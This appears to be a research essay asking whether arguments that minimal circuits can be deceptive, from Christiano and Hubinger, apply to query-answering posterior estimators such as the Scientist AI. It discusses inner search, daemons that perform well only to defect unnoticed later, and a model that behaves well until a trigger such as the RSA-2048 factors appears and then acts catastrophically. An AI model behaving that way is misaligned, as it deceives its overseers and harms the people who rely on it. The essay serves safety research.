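# Do minimal-circuit deception arguments apply to estimators that answer any probabilistic query?

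## Posterior estimators, minimal circuits and the 2018 question

A posterior estimator is a trained neural network that takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Some AI safety researchers would like to build very capable estimators instead of AI agents, which choose actions to reach goals. They hope that a system without goals would have no reason to mislead its users. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero launched with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

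Older, more theoretical work raises a doubt about such systems. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that makes good predictions could have goals of its own. Evan Hubinger argued in reply, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), that minimal circuits can be deceptive. Neither was writing about the Scientist AI, and whether the argument applies to it depends on what the network computes and how tight its computational limits are.

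### Queries and posteriors

The Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A query is a pair (x, y), and its answer is the probability that statement y is true given the context x. The context can contain a piece of evidence, an imagined scenario or an entire dataset.

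The correct answer depends on a prior and on data. The prior, written $P_0$, is the weight that each way the world might be receives before any data come in. The training data, $D_n$, are a list of n observations. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, $P_n$, so that

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten. In the Scientist AI, a theory's prior weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the weight and the biased hypothesis takes two more bits than the fair one, the fair hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.8 and the biased one 0.2. The dataset contains one toss, which landed heads.

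| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of heads | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Biased | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The last column is the previous column divided by its sum, 0.58. For a query with an empty context and the statement "the next toss lands heads", the answer is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.9, or about 0.62, which neither hypothesis would give by itself. If the context instead reports that two more tosses landed heads, the weights shift to 0.41 and 0.59 and the answer rises to 0.74. The dataset is the same in both cases and the new evidence is only in the context, so whatever computes the answer has to take account of that evidence when it is queried.

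Averaging over explanations matters to the proposal's safety because ordinary training can settle on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If it discards the one that predicts harm, the system is confidently wrong about the harm. A posterior keeps all of these explanations in the average.

### The Scientist AI in outline

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a world model and an inference network. The world model proposes theories, each a set of statements linked as causes and effects, in proportion to their posterior weight. The inference network estimates the answer to any query, averaged over theories as in the coin example, and keeps no memory between queries. This division rests on the claim that describing how the world works is usually much simpler than answering questions about it. For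 example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Because the world model can generate as many training examples as computing power allows, the inference network's accuracy should depend on computing power and hardly at all on the amount of real data.

The 2026 version centres on a Predictor, Q, which returns an estimate $Q(y \mid x)$ for any query up to a length limit. A second component, the Explainer, proposes a few unobserved statements that might be relevant to the query. Q assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over several of these sets. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence than a direct guess would.

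A preprocessing step also marks each training record as either something directly established, such as a measurement or a proof, or a claim that somebody made. A flat-Earth web page therefore enters the dataset only as evidence that its publisher made that claim. Training then minimises a loss that reaches zero only when Q equals the posterior on every query. Ordinary program code around Q can withhold an answer if Q estimates too high a risk of harm from releasing it. Bengio and colleagues argue that training towards the posterior in this way makes a dangerous Q very unlikely.

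In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept that the generating component may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator is there to judge them. The design therefore relies mostly on the estimator, which is also the part to which a minimal-circuit argument would apply. Nobody has yet built such an estimator at scale. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, and according to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried its inference methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions.

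### Why the estimator has to economise

Anyone can compute a posterior over two hypotheses by hand, but nobody can do so for a realistic set of statements because there are too many possibilities. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet, given rain, is easy to state, but the probability of rain, given wet grass, is much harder because it requires weighing every other way the grass could have become wet, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler left on. Each relevant yes-or-no statement that the query leaves open doubles the number of cases to sum over, so thirty such statements give about a billion cases and a hundred give more than $10^{30}$.

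The proposed workaround is amortized inference, which trains one network to output posterior probabilities directly instead of redoing the sum for each query. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each answer then takes a quick pass through the network. Extra computation at run time, such as the Explainer's averaging, can refine the answer.

The output is an approximation, and the computing budget affects both its quality and which theories the system relies on. In principle the equations of quantum physics cover every molecule, but the computation needed to draw predictions from them soon becomes impractical as molecules grow, so a system with bounded resources would rely on the rougher theories of chemistry, which need less computation. The 2026 paper likewise treats the posterior as an ideal that Q approaches up to an error set by the budget, and leaves measuring that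 error to future work. A guarantee about the exact posterior therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the network that approximates it. One needs to know what sort of computation gives good answers across many queries while using few resources.

### Circuit size as a measure of computation

Computer scientists can pose that kind of question in terms of Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates that map input bits to output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and a minimal circuit is the smallest one that reaches a stated level of performance on a task or set of tasks.

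A lookup table that tells whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones has to store answers for 1,048,576 inputs. A chain of 19 gates, each of which outputs a one exactly when its two inputs differ, computes the same answers. No circuit of two-input gates can be smaller, because combining 20 inputs into one output takes at least 19 gates. The minimal circuit here exploits the structure of the task, but other tasks may not have structure to exploit.

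A circuit's size measures its computation because a circuit has no loops. Each gate operates once per input, so the number of gates is the number of elementary steps. A program's length doesn't measure computation, since a three-line program can run for a billion steps, and unrolling it into a circuit would take gates for all of them. Searching for the smallest circuit therefore selects for less computation, while searching for the shortest program selects for simplicity and may find one that is extremely slow.

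No one trains a neural network by searching for the smallest circuit, but the idealisation is still useful for an estimator with limited capacity. If a network of fixed size uses some of its capacity on work that doesn't improve its answers, another network of the same size could score better by using that capacity to answer queries. The minimal circuit takes this pressure to its limit and leaves out everything else that shapes a real training run.

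### Can the smallest circuit be a daemon?

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) starts with the ordinary procedure of searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might find what Christiano calls a daemon, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects and predicts well because doing so currently serves its ends. It may, for example, have worked out that the search keeps only good predictors. When conditions change, predicting well may stop serving those ends, and the daemon's outputs may then work against whoever relies on them.

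Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights every program by its length and ignores its running time. A short program can run long enough to simulate a great deal, including agents, without losing weight. Intuitively, the problem was too much computation, which suggested the conjecture that a search selecting only for computational efficiency should not produce daemons. The sharpest form of the question is whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy, can be a daemon.

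To see why a minimal circuit might not be deceptive, suppose a circuit has some gates that compute the prediction and others that compute whether predicting well would serve the circuit's goals. The second group outputs "yes" on every input that counts towards the circuit's score, so replacing it with a constant "yes" would shrink the circuit without changing its outputs on those inputs. The original circuit therefore wasn't minimal, and the smaller one no longer has the gates that could output "no".

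Christiano gives a second version of the intuition. If a daemon solves the problem, some computation inside it does the useful work, and that computation is itself a smaller circuit. Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* examines a related case. A planner who wants a rocket to reach Neptune can think about rockets, or can simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for a design, which may work and yet secretly serve the aliens. In Taylor's toy model, a planner who can see every fact the aliens use can pick the best design without their advice. The planner goes wrong only if the aliens know something the planner can check but not discover, such as a string that a hash function (a function that is easy to run and hard to reverse) turns into an output beginning with 100 zeros. Christiano notes that the question about minimal circuits is easier than Taylor's in this respect,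 because the smallest circuit is by definition at least as small as any circuit that could be extracted from a daemon to do the useful work, whether or not anybody knows how to do the extraction.

### Where the conjecture is hard to pin down

Christiano regarded vagueness as the most serious obstacle. "Daemon", "optimization" and "generic problem" had no agreed definitions, so there was no theorem to prove. He expected better concepts to come out of work on the problem and didn't think they were needed before starting.

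The conjecture's scope depends heavily on the word "generic", as the discussion under the post shows. Christiano expected that the conjecture would have to exclude problems with goal-directed behaviour built into them, or else define "daemon" carefully. One commenter agreed and gave the example of a circuit whose task is to simulate any Turing machine (a formal model of a computer program) for a set number of steps. If the program it is given simulates a person, the minimal circuit for the task runs a simulated agent with goals. Another commenter proposed a circuit trained to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict well, it has to model the opponent, and an opponent who knows that later games will differ can behave one way during training and another way afterwards. These examples make the conjecture harder to apply to the Scientist AI, which should be able to answer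 questions about what people and other AI systems will do. Bengio and colleagues stress that modelling an agent is different from being one, but a conjecture restricted to generic problems gives no assurance about such queries either way.

Christiano also raised a difficulty with proving the conjecture. The natural way to show that no daemon is minimal is to give a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit with the same performance. But the parts of a circuit can be too entangled to separate, as in the extreme case of a cryptographically obfuscated daemon, and then no efficient procedure can find the smaller circuit. The conjecture may still be true, since obfuscation normally adds gates and a smaller original would still exist. A proof cannot, however, rely on splitting the gates into two groups and removing one, which rules out most of the obvious strategies.

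Wei Dai pointed out a limit of the intuition itself. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans mostly pursue things that led to descendants in the ancestral environment, such as tasty food and friends. Dai suggested that a minimal circuit for the same task would also pursue such subgoals directly, because reasoning back from the final goal every time takes more computation, and that it would keep pursuing them in new environments where they no longer help.

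Christiano accepted the point and distinguished upstream from downstream daemons. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance in training, as the appetite for food once led to having descendants. A downstream daemon performs well as a means to something else, such as its own survival. The argument from removable gates applies only to downstream daemons, because only they contain the removable step "should I perform well?" Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely to arise but easier to handle, because testers can try a wide range of situations and catch the mismatch between the daemon's goal and good performance. A downstream daemon, by contrast, would be looking for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

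### What remains to settle

Christiano doubted that the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training also involves a strong simplicity prior, which favours hypotheses or programs with short descriptions. For example, a typical network reuses the same weights in many places, which keeps its description short relative to the computation it performs. He thought minimal circuits were worth studying because they resemble more important problems and people have unusually clear intuitions about them.

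The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, and that preference is part of the posterior the estimator is meant to match. Any bias in training towards simple networks separately affects how the estimator matches that posterior. The limited budget also favours economical computation, which is the pressure that minimal circuits isolate. Christiano's conjecture would have been somewhat reassuring about this last pressure, but he later called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to the 2018 question.

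Does Hubinger's argument apply to an estimator that answers any probabilistic query but is trained only to match a posterior? If so, could designers avoid it by narrowing the query distribution (the probability of drawing each query in training), or by fixing a finite list of complete queries, including their contexts, before training and having the estimator answer only those afterwards?

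## Hubinger's argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive

Hubinger's answer to Christiano concerns tasks that involve learning. If a circuit only has to tell photographs of sparrows from photographs of finches, the smallest circuit can have the difference built in. In a learning task, the circuit has to learn from examples in its input. The input might contain twenty labelled photographs of anything and one unlabelled photograph for the circuit to label. A system that gets good at such tasks has learned how to learn, which machine learning researchers call meta-learning.

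*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* concludes that there is a single natural task whose smallest circuit is deceptive if two assumptions hold. The first is that the smallest circuit for some natural set of tasks searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for acting in each situation, and then runs the policy it finds. The second is that the policy it finds on one of those tasks is deceptive.

In the 2019 argument, Hubinger counts a system's behaviour as deceptive if the system generalises from its training in a way that does serious harm in some situation. The harm may come from a hidden goal, but the proof doesn't require one. Hubinger had earlier co-written an analysis of deceptive alignment, a narrower concept in which a system performs well during training so that training will select it.

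### Tasks as Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a task that unfolds in steps. For a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial temperature, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next temperature, given the current temperature and action. Each step has a reward, such as one point when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state includes information about them.

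A task $T = (X, A, p, P, r)$ consists of states $X$, actions $A$, a starting distribution $p$, a transition rule $P$ and a reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, and $V_T(\pi)$ is the average total reward it earns. A circuit can serve as a policy if its input bits encode the state and its output bits encode the action. We can then look for the smallest circuit whose value reaches a threshold $B$.

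Hubinger adds a test, $C(\pi, x)$, which is true when policy $\pi$ behaves deceptively in state $x$, and leaves open how one would carry it out. A policy counts as deceptive if the test is true in even one state:

$$C(\pi) \iff \exists x \in X : C(\pi, x).$$

### Three toy tasks

In each of the following tasks, the starting state contains a few solved examples and one unsolved case, each with three yes-or-no features. The only action is to answer yes or no, which ends the task and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

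| Task | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features that match all the solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mushroom edible? | Pale cap | Ring on the stem | Grows on wood | 2 |
| Is the parcel urgent? | Heavy | Insured | Red label | 3 |
| Is it safe to open the valve? | Warning light off | Pressure low | Daytime | 1 and 2 |

Suppose the smallest circuit with an average value of at least 0.95 on these tasks works by search. It compares feature 1 with the solved examples, then feature 2, then feature 3, and answers the unsolved case with the first feature that matched every time. It's always right on mushrooms and parcels. In the valve task, the light and the pressure gauge agreed in all the solved examples, so the circuit uses the light. But in one start out of ten, the bulb has burnt out while the pressure is high, and the circuit answers that opening the valve is safe.

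The circuit's value on the valve task is 0.9, and its average over the three tasks is (1 + 1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.967, which is above the threshold. If the test $C$ classifies "open the valve under high pressure" as deceptive behaviour, the valve task is Hubinger's $T_{bad}$ and the searching circuit is $\pi_{learn}$.

For only three tasks, a smaller circuit could have the right feature for each one wired in. The supposition is plausible only if the tasks are so many and so varied that learning takes fewer gates than storing the answers, as Hubinger expects.

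### Merging the tasks

Christiano's question was about a single problem, so Hubinger merges the set of tasks, $\mathcal{T}$, into one large task, $T^*$. Its states are the disjoint union of the states of the separate tasks,

$$X^* = \bigsqcup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} T_X,$$

where $T_X$ stands for the states of task $T$, and the other parts of a task get subscripts in the same way. "Disjoint" means that every state keeps a label for the task it came from, so two tasks that happen to share a state don't run together. Each state also keeps the actions and rewards of its own task.

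Each run of the merged task starts with one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and then a starting state from that task, so $p^*(x) = T_p(x)/|\mathcal{T}|$, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tasks. Transitions within a task are unchanged, and transitions between tasks have probability zero. The threshold stays the same, $B^* = B$. In the toy example, a third of all runs start with a mushroom, a third with a parcel and a third with the valve, and the burnt-out bulb appears in one run in thirty.

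The value of any policy on the merged task then works out as

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \int_{T_X} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\, T_p(x_0)\, V_T(\pi \mid x_0)\, dx_0 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

The first step groups the starting states, $x_0$, by task. A run that begins in one task never leaves it, so the step can replace each start's merged value with its value in the original task. Summing over the starts within each task then gives that task's ordinary value. For the toy circuit, the sum is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0.3, which is again 0.967.

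A circuit therefore reaches the threshold on the merged task exactly when it reaches the threshold on average over the separate tasks. The smallest circuit that does so is the same in both cases, so $\pi^* = \pi_{learn}$, provided ties for smallest are broken the same way. The states of $T^*$ include those of $T_{bad}$, and $\pi_{learn}$ behaves deceptively in at least one of those. The minimal circuit for the single task $T^*$ is therefore deceptive.

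The weights are equal only for convenience. If the valve task came up half as often in both the average and the merged task, the two scores would still match.

### Where the premises carry the weight

The proof is short because its premises contain nearly everything in dispute. One commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so $C$ could be any yes-or-no property of a policy in a state. If $C$ means "gives excellent medical advice", the same proof shows that when the minimal circuit for a set of tasks gives excellent advice on one of them, so does the minimal circuit for the merged task.

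The commenter also noticed that the proof never uses the premise about search. It requires only a circuit that is minimal for the average and deceptive on some task, however the circuit works. The converse also holds, because a single task is a set with one member. So a minimal circuit for some set of tasks can be deceptive if and only if a minimal circuit for some single task can be.

Hubinger agreed that the proof generalises, but replied that the account of search is there to make the premises believable. In other settings, he would be much less confident that anything satisfied them. The proof therefore extends deception from a set of tasks to a single task only if a minimal circuit for some realistic set of tasks does something harmful on one of them.

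The case for inner search starts from current practice. When engineers want a computer to classify images according to some training data, they train a model on the data, and Hubinger finds it quite plausible that the fastest method for all such tasks has the same form. This is suggestive at best. Engineers may train models only because they don't know how to write the program directly, but the minimal circuit is the smallest one that does the task, whether or not anyone could find it.

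Hubinger also cites an argument by Ortega and colleagues that meta-learning can arise without anyone setting up a collection of learning tasks, if a system has limited capacity and its data come from a single source. Another commenter objected that Ortega and colleagues had shown only that data from one source can be equivalent to data from several, and had not discussed trained models that run their own searches. Hubinger accepted this description of the proof but took the broader point to be that a model can pick up a learning algorithm from a task that nobody designed to teach one.

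The premise about harm holds only if the scoring lets a harmful circuit pass. Opening the valve at the wrong moment lowers the toy circuit's reward, and the circuit passes only because the threshold is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.98 it would fail, and the smallest circuit that passed would have to treat the valve differently. A minimal circuit can do harm in some state only if the threshold leaves room for the lost reward, the reward doesn't penalize the harm, or the state never comes up in the runs that are scored. Hubinger's definition allows the last case, because the test $C$ covers every state in $X$, while the value depends only on the states that a run can reach.

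The informal version of the argument has a related problem. Hubinger suggests finding a set of tasks that calls for search and then adding a task on which the search goes wrong. But the smallest circuit for the larger set might contain a few extra gates that treat the new task as a special case. The formal proof avoids this by assuming that the bad task is in the set from the start. If there are thousands of tasks and the threshold applies to their average score, one bad task barely changes that average, so the smallest circuit would usually do without the extra gates.

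When a commenter asked how failures like the valve failure differ from failures to generalise, Hubinger answered that they are one type of generalisation failure. He worries about a type that no amount of training data would reveal. His example is a model that behaves perfectly until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then does something catastrophic. Testers can't check how the model responds to the factors unless they can produce them.

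Generalisation can also fail without inner search. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger considers spheres bouncing in a cube, with training data in which each sphere hits only its near neighbours. The shortest program would probably handle collisions between any two spheres, because a general rule is shorter than a restricted one. A program selected for speed would check only the neighbours, and would go wrong once the spheres began to mix. Hubinger thinks that sufficiently varied data would fix this. The account of inner search is meant to explain why variety might not be enough, since variety makes search worthwhile.

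### The fastest search does not find the fastest policy

The intuition behind Christiano's conjecture was that a minimal circuit has no gates to spare for checking whether it should perform well. This does not apply to a circuit that runs an inner search, because the policy the search finds has no gates of its own. The policy is a string of bits that describes a rule or a program, and the circuit runs it on the same general-purpose gates that run every other candidate. If the policy includes a harmful step, deleting gates to remove that step would also spoil the circuit's work on other tasks.

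Choosing the smallest circuit does limit the search and the running of the policy together, but it puts very little pressure on the policy itself. A researcher whom Hubinger mentored in 2022 wrote the cost of an inner search as

$$n(m + f + l) + f^*,$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates the search tries, $m$ is the cost of generating a candidate, $f$ is the cost of running it on practice examples, $l$ is the cost of scoring the result, and $f^*$ is the cost of running the winner on the real input. The number of candidates is probably very large, and $f^*$ is about as large as $f$.

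Suppose the search tries 1,000 candidates, and that generating one takes 10 steps, running it takes 100 and scoring it takes 5. The search then takes 115,000 steps, and the final run of the winner adds another 100, less than 0.1% of the total. Trying one more candidate takes 115 steps and can save at most the 100 steps of the final run. The search that uses the fewest steps therefore stops at the first candidate that is good enough.

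A small circuit would tend to draw its candidates from a fast group, because the total would drop from 115,100 to 65,050 if every candidate took 50 steps instead of 100. But if the winner needed 200 steps and all the others still needed 50, the total would rise only to 65,350, an increase of less than half a per cent. The extra 150 steps might be plenty for a policy to work out whether it is still in training.

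In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger describes the algorithms that a fast search selects as the most "reachable", meaning that the search can get to them quickly. They are likely to be simple, since a simple algorithm takes little effort to specify. Selecting the outer program for speed can therefore favour simplicity in the algorithm it finds, and Hubinger thinks strong selection for simplicity favours programs with harmful aims.

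Hubinger often writes "fastest" where the proof has "smallest". The proof is about the number of gates, and circuits with the same number of gates can take different amounts of time. For example, a chain of 19 gates can check whether 20 bits contain an odd number of ones, but it takes 19 steps if each gate has to wait for the one before. If the gates instead combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, the same 19 gates take 5 steps. Hubinger also notes that the number of gates is itself a kind of description length, because writing a circuit down means listing its gates, so even the search for a minimal circuit selects somewhat for simplicity.

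### Forwarding

The argument would fail if the pressure towards small circuits also applied to the search inside them, so that the search found the smallest policy for its task. Researchers call this property forwarding. Hubinger listed it as an open problem in 2019, asking which training processes produce models that would themselves use the same process.

Christiano accepted Hubinger's counterexample but thought that something like forwarding might still be possible. Suppose a safe search method penalised computation in the right places and kept up with unsafe methods. A model found by this method might still run an unsafe search of its own and base a forecast on the result. A human judging a long-range forecast couldn't check it directly, so they would have to go by how the model arrived at it. If the judge understood why safe search is better, they would score forecasts produced that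 way higher, and training would push the model to search safely internally too. Christiano found it unclear whether this would work at every level, but promising enough that the counterexample shouldn't deter researchers from penalising computation.

In 2022, a student of Hubinger's tried to find a forwarding prior more directly, by looking for a measure under which the search that scores best uses the same measure to choose among its own candidates. There was some reason to hope that a mixture of speed and simplicity would work. Fast searches tend to find simple programs, as in Hubinger's argument, and simple searches also tend to find fast programs. A simple search can't determine in advance which programs run forever, so it does best to run many of them in parallel, and the fast ones finish first.

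The student's toy model was dovetailing, a way to search an endless list of programs without getting stuck on one that never stops. In each round the search adds the next program on the list and then runs every program it has so far for one more step. If program number 3 needs 10 steps, it finishes in round 12, and so does program number 9 if it needs 4 steps. The search thus trades a program's place on the list against its running time. The list runs from short programs to long ones, and since the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, a 20-bit program has to wait about a million rounds for its turn. In effect, the search picks the program with the lowest value of

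$$a \times \text{running time} + b \times \exp(\text{length}),$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ depend on how many programs it adds and how many steps it runs in each round.

Forwarding would require weights under which the search selects a dovetailer with those same weights. But the number of bits needed to write the weights into the program can change sharply between nearly equal weights. Storing the ratio 1/2 takes about one bit, while storing the nearly equal 50/99 takes about twelve. A small change in the outer weights can therefore produce a large change in the inner ones, and nothing brings the two closer. The programs available for selection also differ from one level of search to the next. The model makes strong assumptions, so these problems don't rule out forwarding for other kinds of search.

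Tree-shaped circuits came closer. In a tree, each gate's output can feed only one other gate, rather than any number as in an ordinary circuit, though the original inputs can still be used any number of times. Different tasks then can't share intermediate results, so the circuit needs a separate part for each. Replacing an unnecessarily large part with its smallest version would shrink the whole circuit, so every part of the smallest tree must already be as small as possible. This is forwarding from the set of tasks to each task in it, though the student had only a sketch of a proof.

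Banning sharing can make circuits far larger. Suppose a calculation has 30 stages, and each stage uses the result of the previous one twice. An ordinary circuit needs a few gates per stage, but a tree has to recompute everything below each stage, so its size doubles every time and ends up above a billion gates. One reader suggested searching through ordinary circuits and penalising each by the size it would have as a tree. The circuits would then take less computation to run, but the selection pressure would be the same, and it penalises the reuse that lets one procedure serve many cases. A tree that compares many hypotheses grows with each one it considers, so the smallest trees would tend to memorise. The student concluded that they probably can't generalise at all. If so, trees avoid Hubinger's argument because they lack the general procedure that made the estimator useful.

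Two other proposals were meant to make the winner's own running time count for more. One was to give the model a tool that runs a candidate program on a training set and reports its score using very little compute, so that $f$ and $l$ would add almost nothing to the total. With the earlier numbers, the search would still use 10,000 steps to generate candidates and 100 for the final run, so the winner's share would rise only to about one per cent. The pressure would then fall mainly on how quickly the search can generate candidates, which again favours simple ones. A model might also use the tool for unrelated calculations to reduce the compute they take.

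The other proposal was to let the model either answer directly or write a program to answer for it, and to penalize only the program that finally gives the answer. But if the model sees the question before it writes the program, it can work out the answer first and write a program that just prints it. If it doesn't see the question, it can't tailor the program to the problem, which was the reason for searching.

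The student also considered penalising depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output. But the hardest task sets the limit on depth, so circuits for easier tasks can perform any computation that fits within it. It was also unclear whether a forwarding prior has to exist. The standard theorems that guarantee a fixed point require small changes in the outer prior to cause small changes in the inner one, and here a tiny change can cause a completely different search to be selected. The student reported that roughly none of the summer's ideas worked.

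A second researcher whom Hubinger mentored reviewed the work on speed priors in December 2022 and again called forwarding the central problem. The researcher made some new proposals, described another failed one in an appendix, and warned that it was unclear how well arguments about circuits and abstract programs carry over to neural networks.

### How the argument has held up

Hubinger later came to see the problem as wider than the 2019 argument suggests. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he observed that the simplest search algorithm won't necessarily judge its candidates by the standard of simplicity that selected it, so a simplicity prior may also fail to carry over to the search it selects. Avoiding strong selection for small circuits therefore wouldn't make inner search safe. He thought a bias towards speed would probably make AI systems safer, though it might make them less capable,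 but he doubted that it could solve the problem by itself.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that real training gets close to minimal circuits. In a pattern called double descent, a neural network's performance on new data often improves as the network gets larger, then gets worse around the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then improves again. The smallest network that fits the data would fall on the worst part of this curve, so developers have good reason to train much larger ones. Hubinger replies that the pattern concerns total size. Networks with very different ratios of depth to width can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth might not hurt performance much.

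In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current large language models seemed "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. Good behaviour in current models is weak evidence against the 2019 argument, which predicts harm on some input and is compatible with good behaviour on nearly all others.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo makes a more general criticism in *What just happened*, his August 2026 retrospective on the field. He admires the conceptual work of the field's early years, including the idea that a trained system might have goals different from the objective it was trained on, but he thinks people in this community often treated informal, abstract arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. Ngo wasn't writing about minimal circuits, and the merging step in Hubinger's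 proof is formal. But his criticism does fit the proof's premises, which rest on an analogy with what engineers do and on an expectation about what a quick search is likely to find.

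## The case that the argument covers estimators that answer any query

Hubinger's premises require a set of natural tasks so varied that a circuit needs fewer gates to learn than to store the answers. An estimator that answers arbitrary queries seems to meet this requirement, because its queries include every learning problem that fits within the length limit.

No published work appears to make this case against the Scientist AI. The closest is *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), in which Hubinger and co-authors raise the forwarding problem for language models that they treat as predictors of the world. Bengio and colleagues list inner optimizers (searches that training has produced inside a network) among the objections they answer. Neither group translates the 2019 proof into the terms of a posterior estimator, so any such translation and the toy calculations that go with it are new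 derivations from the definitions on both sides.

### A learning problem is a query

Hubinger's example of a learning task is "classify this image according to this training data". In a query to an estimator, the context would list the training data (photograph 1 shows a sparrow, photograph 2 shows a finch, and so on up to photograph 20) and then describe photograph 21. The statement would be "photograph 21 shows a finch". This query has the form Bengio and colleagues expect in practice, with a short statement and a context that lists conditions joined by "and".

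The valve task works the same way. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to three rules for when the valve is safe to open: when the warning light is off, when the pressure is low, and when it is daytime. The solved examples in the context eliminate the daytime rule and fit the other two equally well, so each of those has a posterior probability of 0.5. In the unsolved case the light is off and the pressure is high. The light rule implies that the valve is safe and the pressure rule implies that it isn't, so the correct answer to the query is 0.5.

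The searching circuit in the toy example tried the light first and stopped when it fitted the examples. Used as an estimator, it would give an answer close to 1. Hubinger's argument predicts this kind of mistake, in which a search finds one rule that fits the examples, and running that rule gives a confident answer even though the posterior is divided.

### Matching the terms

| Hubinger's proof | Posterior estimator |
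|---|---|
| State | A query (x, y) |
| Action | The probability that the estimator reports |
| Policy | The estimator Q |
| Task | A family of similar queries, such as all the valve queries |
| Starting distribution | How often training draws each query |
| Transition rule | None, because every query ends after one answer |
| Reward | Minus the loss, which grows as the answer moves away from the posterior |
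| Threshold $B$ | The largest average loss that counts as good enough, $\varepsilon$ |
| Test for deceptive behaviour, $C$ | Whether the answer to a query is harmful |

The policy that the inner search finds also corresponds to the rule or hypothesis that the estimator fits to the context and then runs.

The difference in reward makes Hubinger's second premise harder to satisfy than it was in 2019. The designer of a Markov decision process chooses the reward and can forget to penalise some harm. An estimator is rewarded for answering each query with a value close to the posterior, and a query can be about harm. An estimator that understates the danger of opening the valve therefore loses reward if training includes a query about it.

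### The reduction for an estimator

Bengio and colleagues require the training loss to be an average over queries,

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[J_{(x,y)}(Q)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the query distribution and $J_{(x,y)}(Q)$ is the loss on a single query. If we sort the queries into families and write $w_i$ for the share of the training weight that falls on family $i$, the same loss becomes

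$$J(Q) = \sum_i w_i\, J_i(Q).$$

Hubinger had to construct a merged task whose value was the average over the separate tasks. The designers of an estimator have already done this by writing down their training objective.

Let $Q_\varepsilon$ be the smallest circuit with $J(Q) \le \varepsilon$. Suppose that $Q_\varepsilon$ handles some families of queries by searching for a rule that fits the context and then running that rule. Suppose also that the rule it finds gives a harmful answer to some query in the family it was trained on. Then the smallest estimator within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior gives a harmful answer for a single natural objective.

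An estimator's training was already a single task, so the conclusion just repeats the supposition about the harmful answer and needs very little further proof. As in the original argument, the supposition about search serves only to make the one about the harmful answer believable.

The translation does fix one weakness in Hubinger's informal version, which has to add the task on which the search goes wrong. With arbitrary queries, the family already includes a query containing any dataset on which the search goes wrong, as long as the dataset fits within the length limit. Whether the circuit uses gates to get that query right depends on how much loss the mistake causes.

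### Why a small estimator might search

When each context in the valve family has twenty solved examples with three features each, the features take up 60 bits, and each of the three rules determines all the labels from the features. About 3.5 × 10^18 sets of examples are therefore consistent with at least one rule, and a lookup table would need an entry for each. A circuit can instead check a feature against the labels with 39 gates, 20 to compare and 19 to combine the results. Checking all three features and picking the first that fits takes fewer than 130 gates.

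In a footnote to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger makes the general point that a lookup table grows with every problem, while a learning algorithm takes constant time per problem, so with enough problems the table uses more resources.

One commenter on the post argued that a program selected for economy shouldn't contain a search, because it could contain the search's result instead. If there are several possible tasks, the program could use a few nested conditions to identify the current one and apply the right stored policy. Hubinger replied that it seems hard to beat an algorithm that repeatedly steps downhill when the task is to find the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would fail there but still expected the best program to be a combination of very good heuristics.

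The commenter's objection is weaker for an estimator. The labels in a context can take either value, so a circuit must work out their consequences when the query arrives instead of having them wired in.

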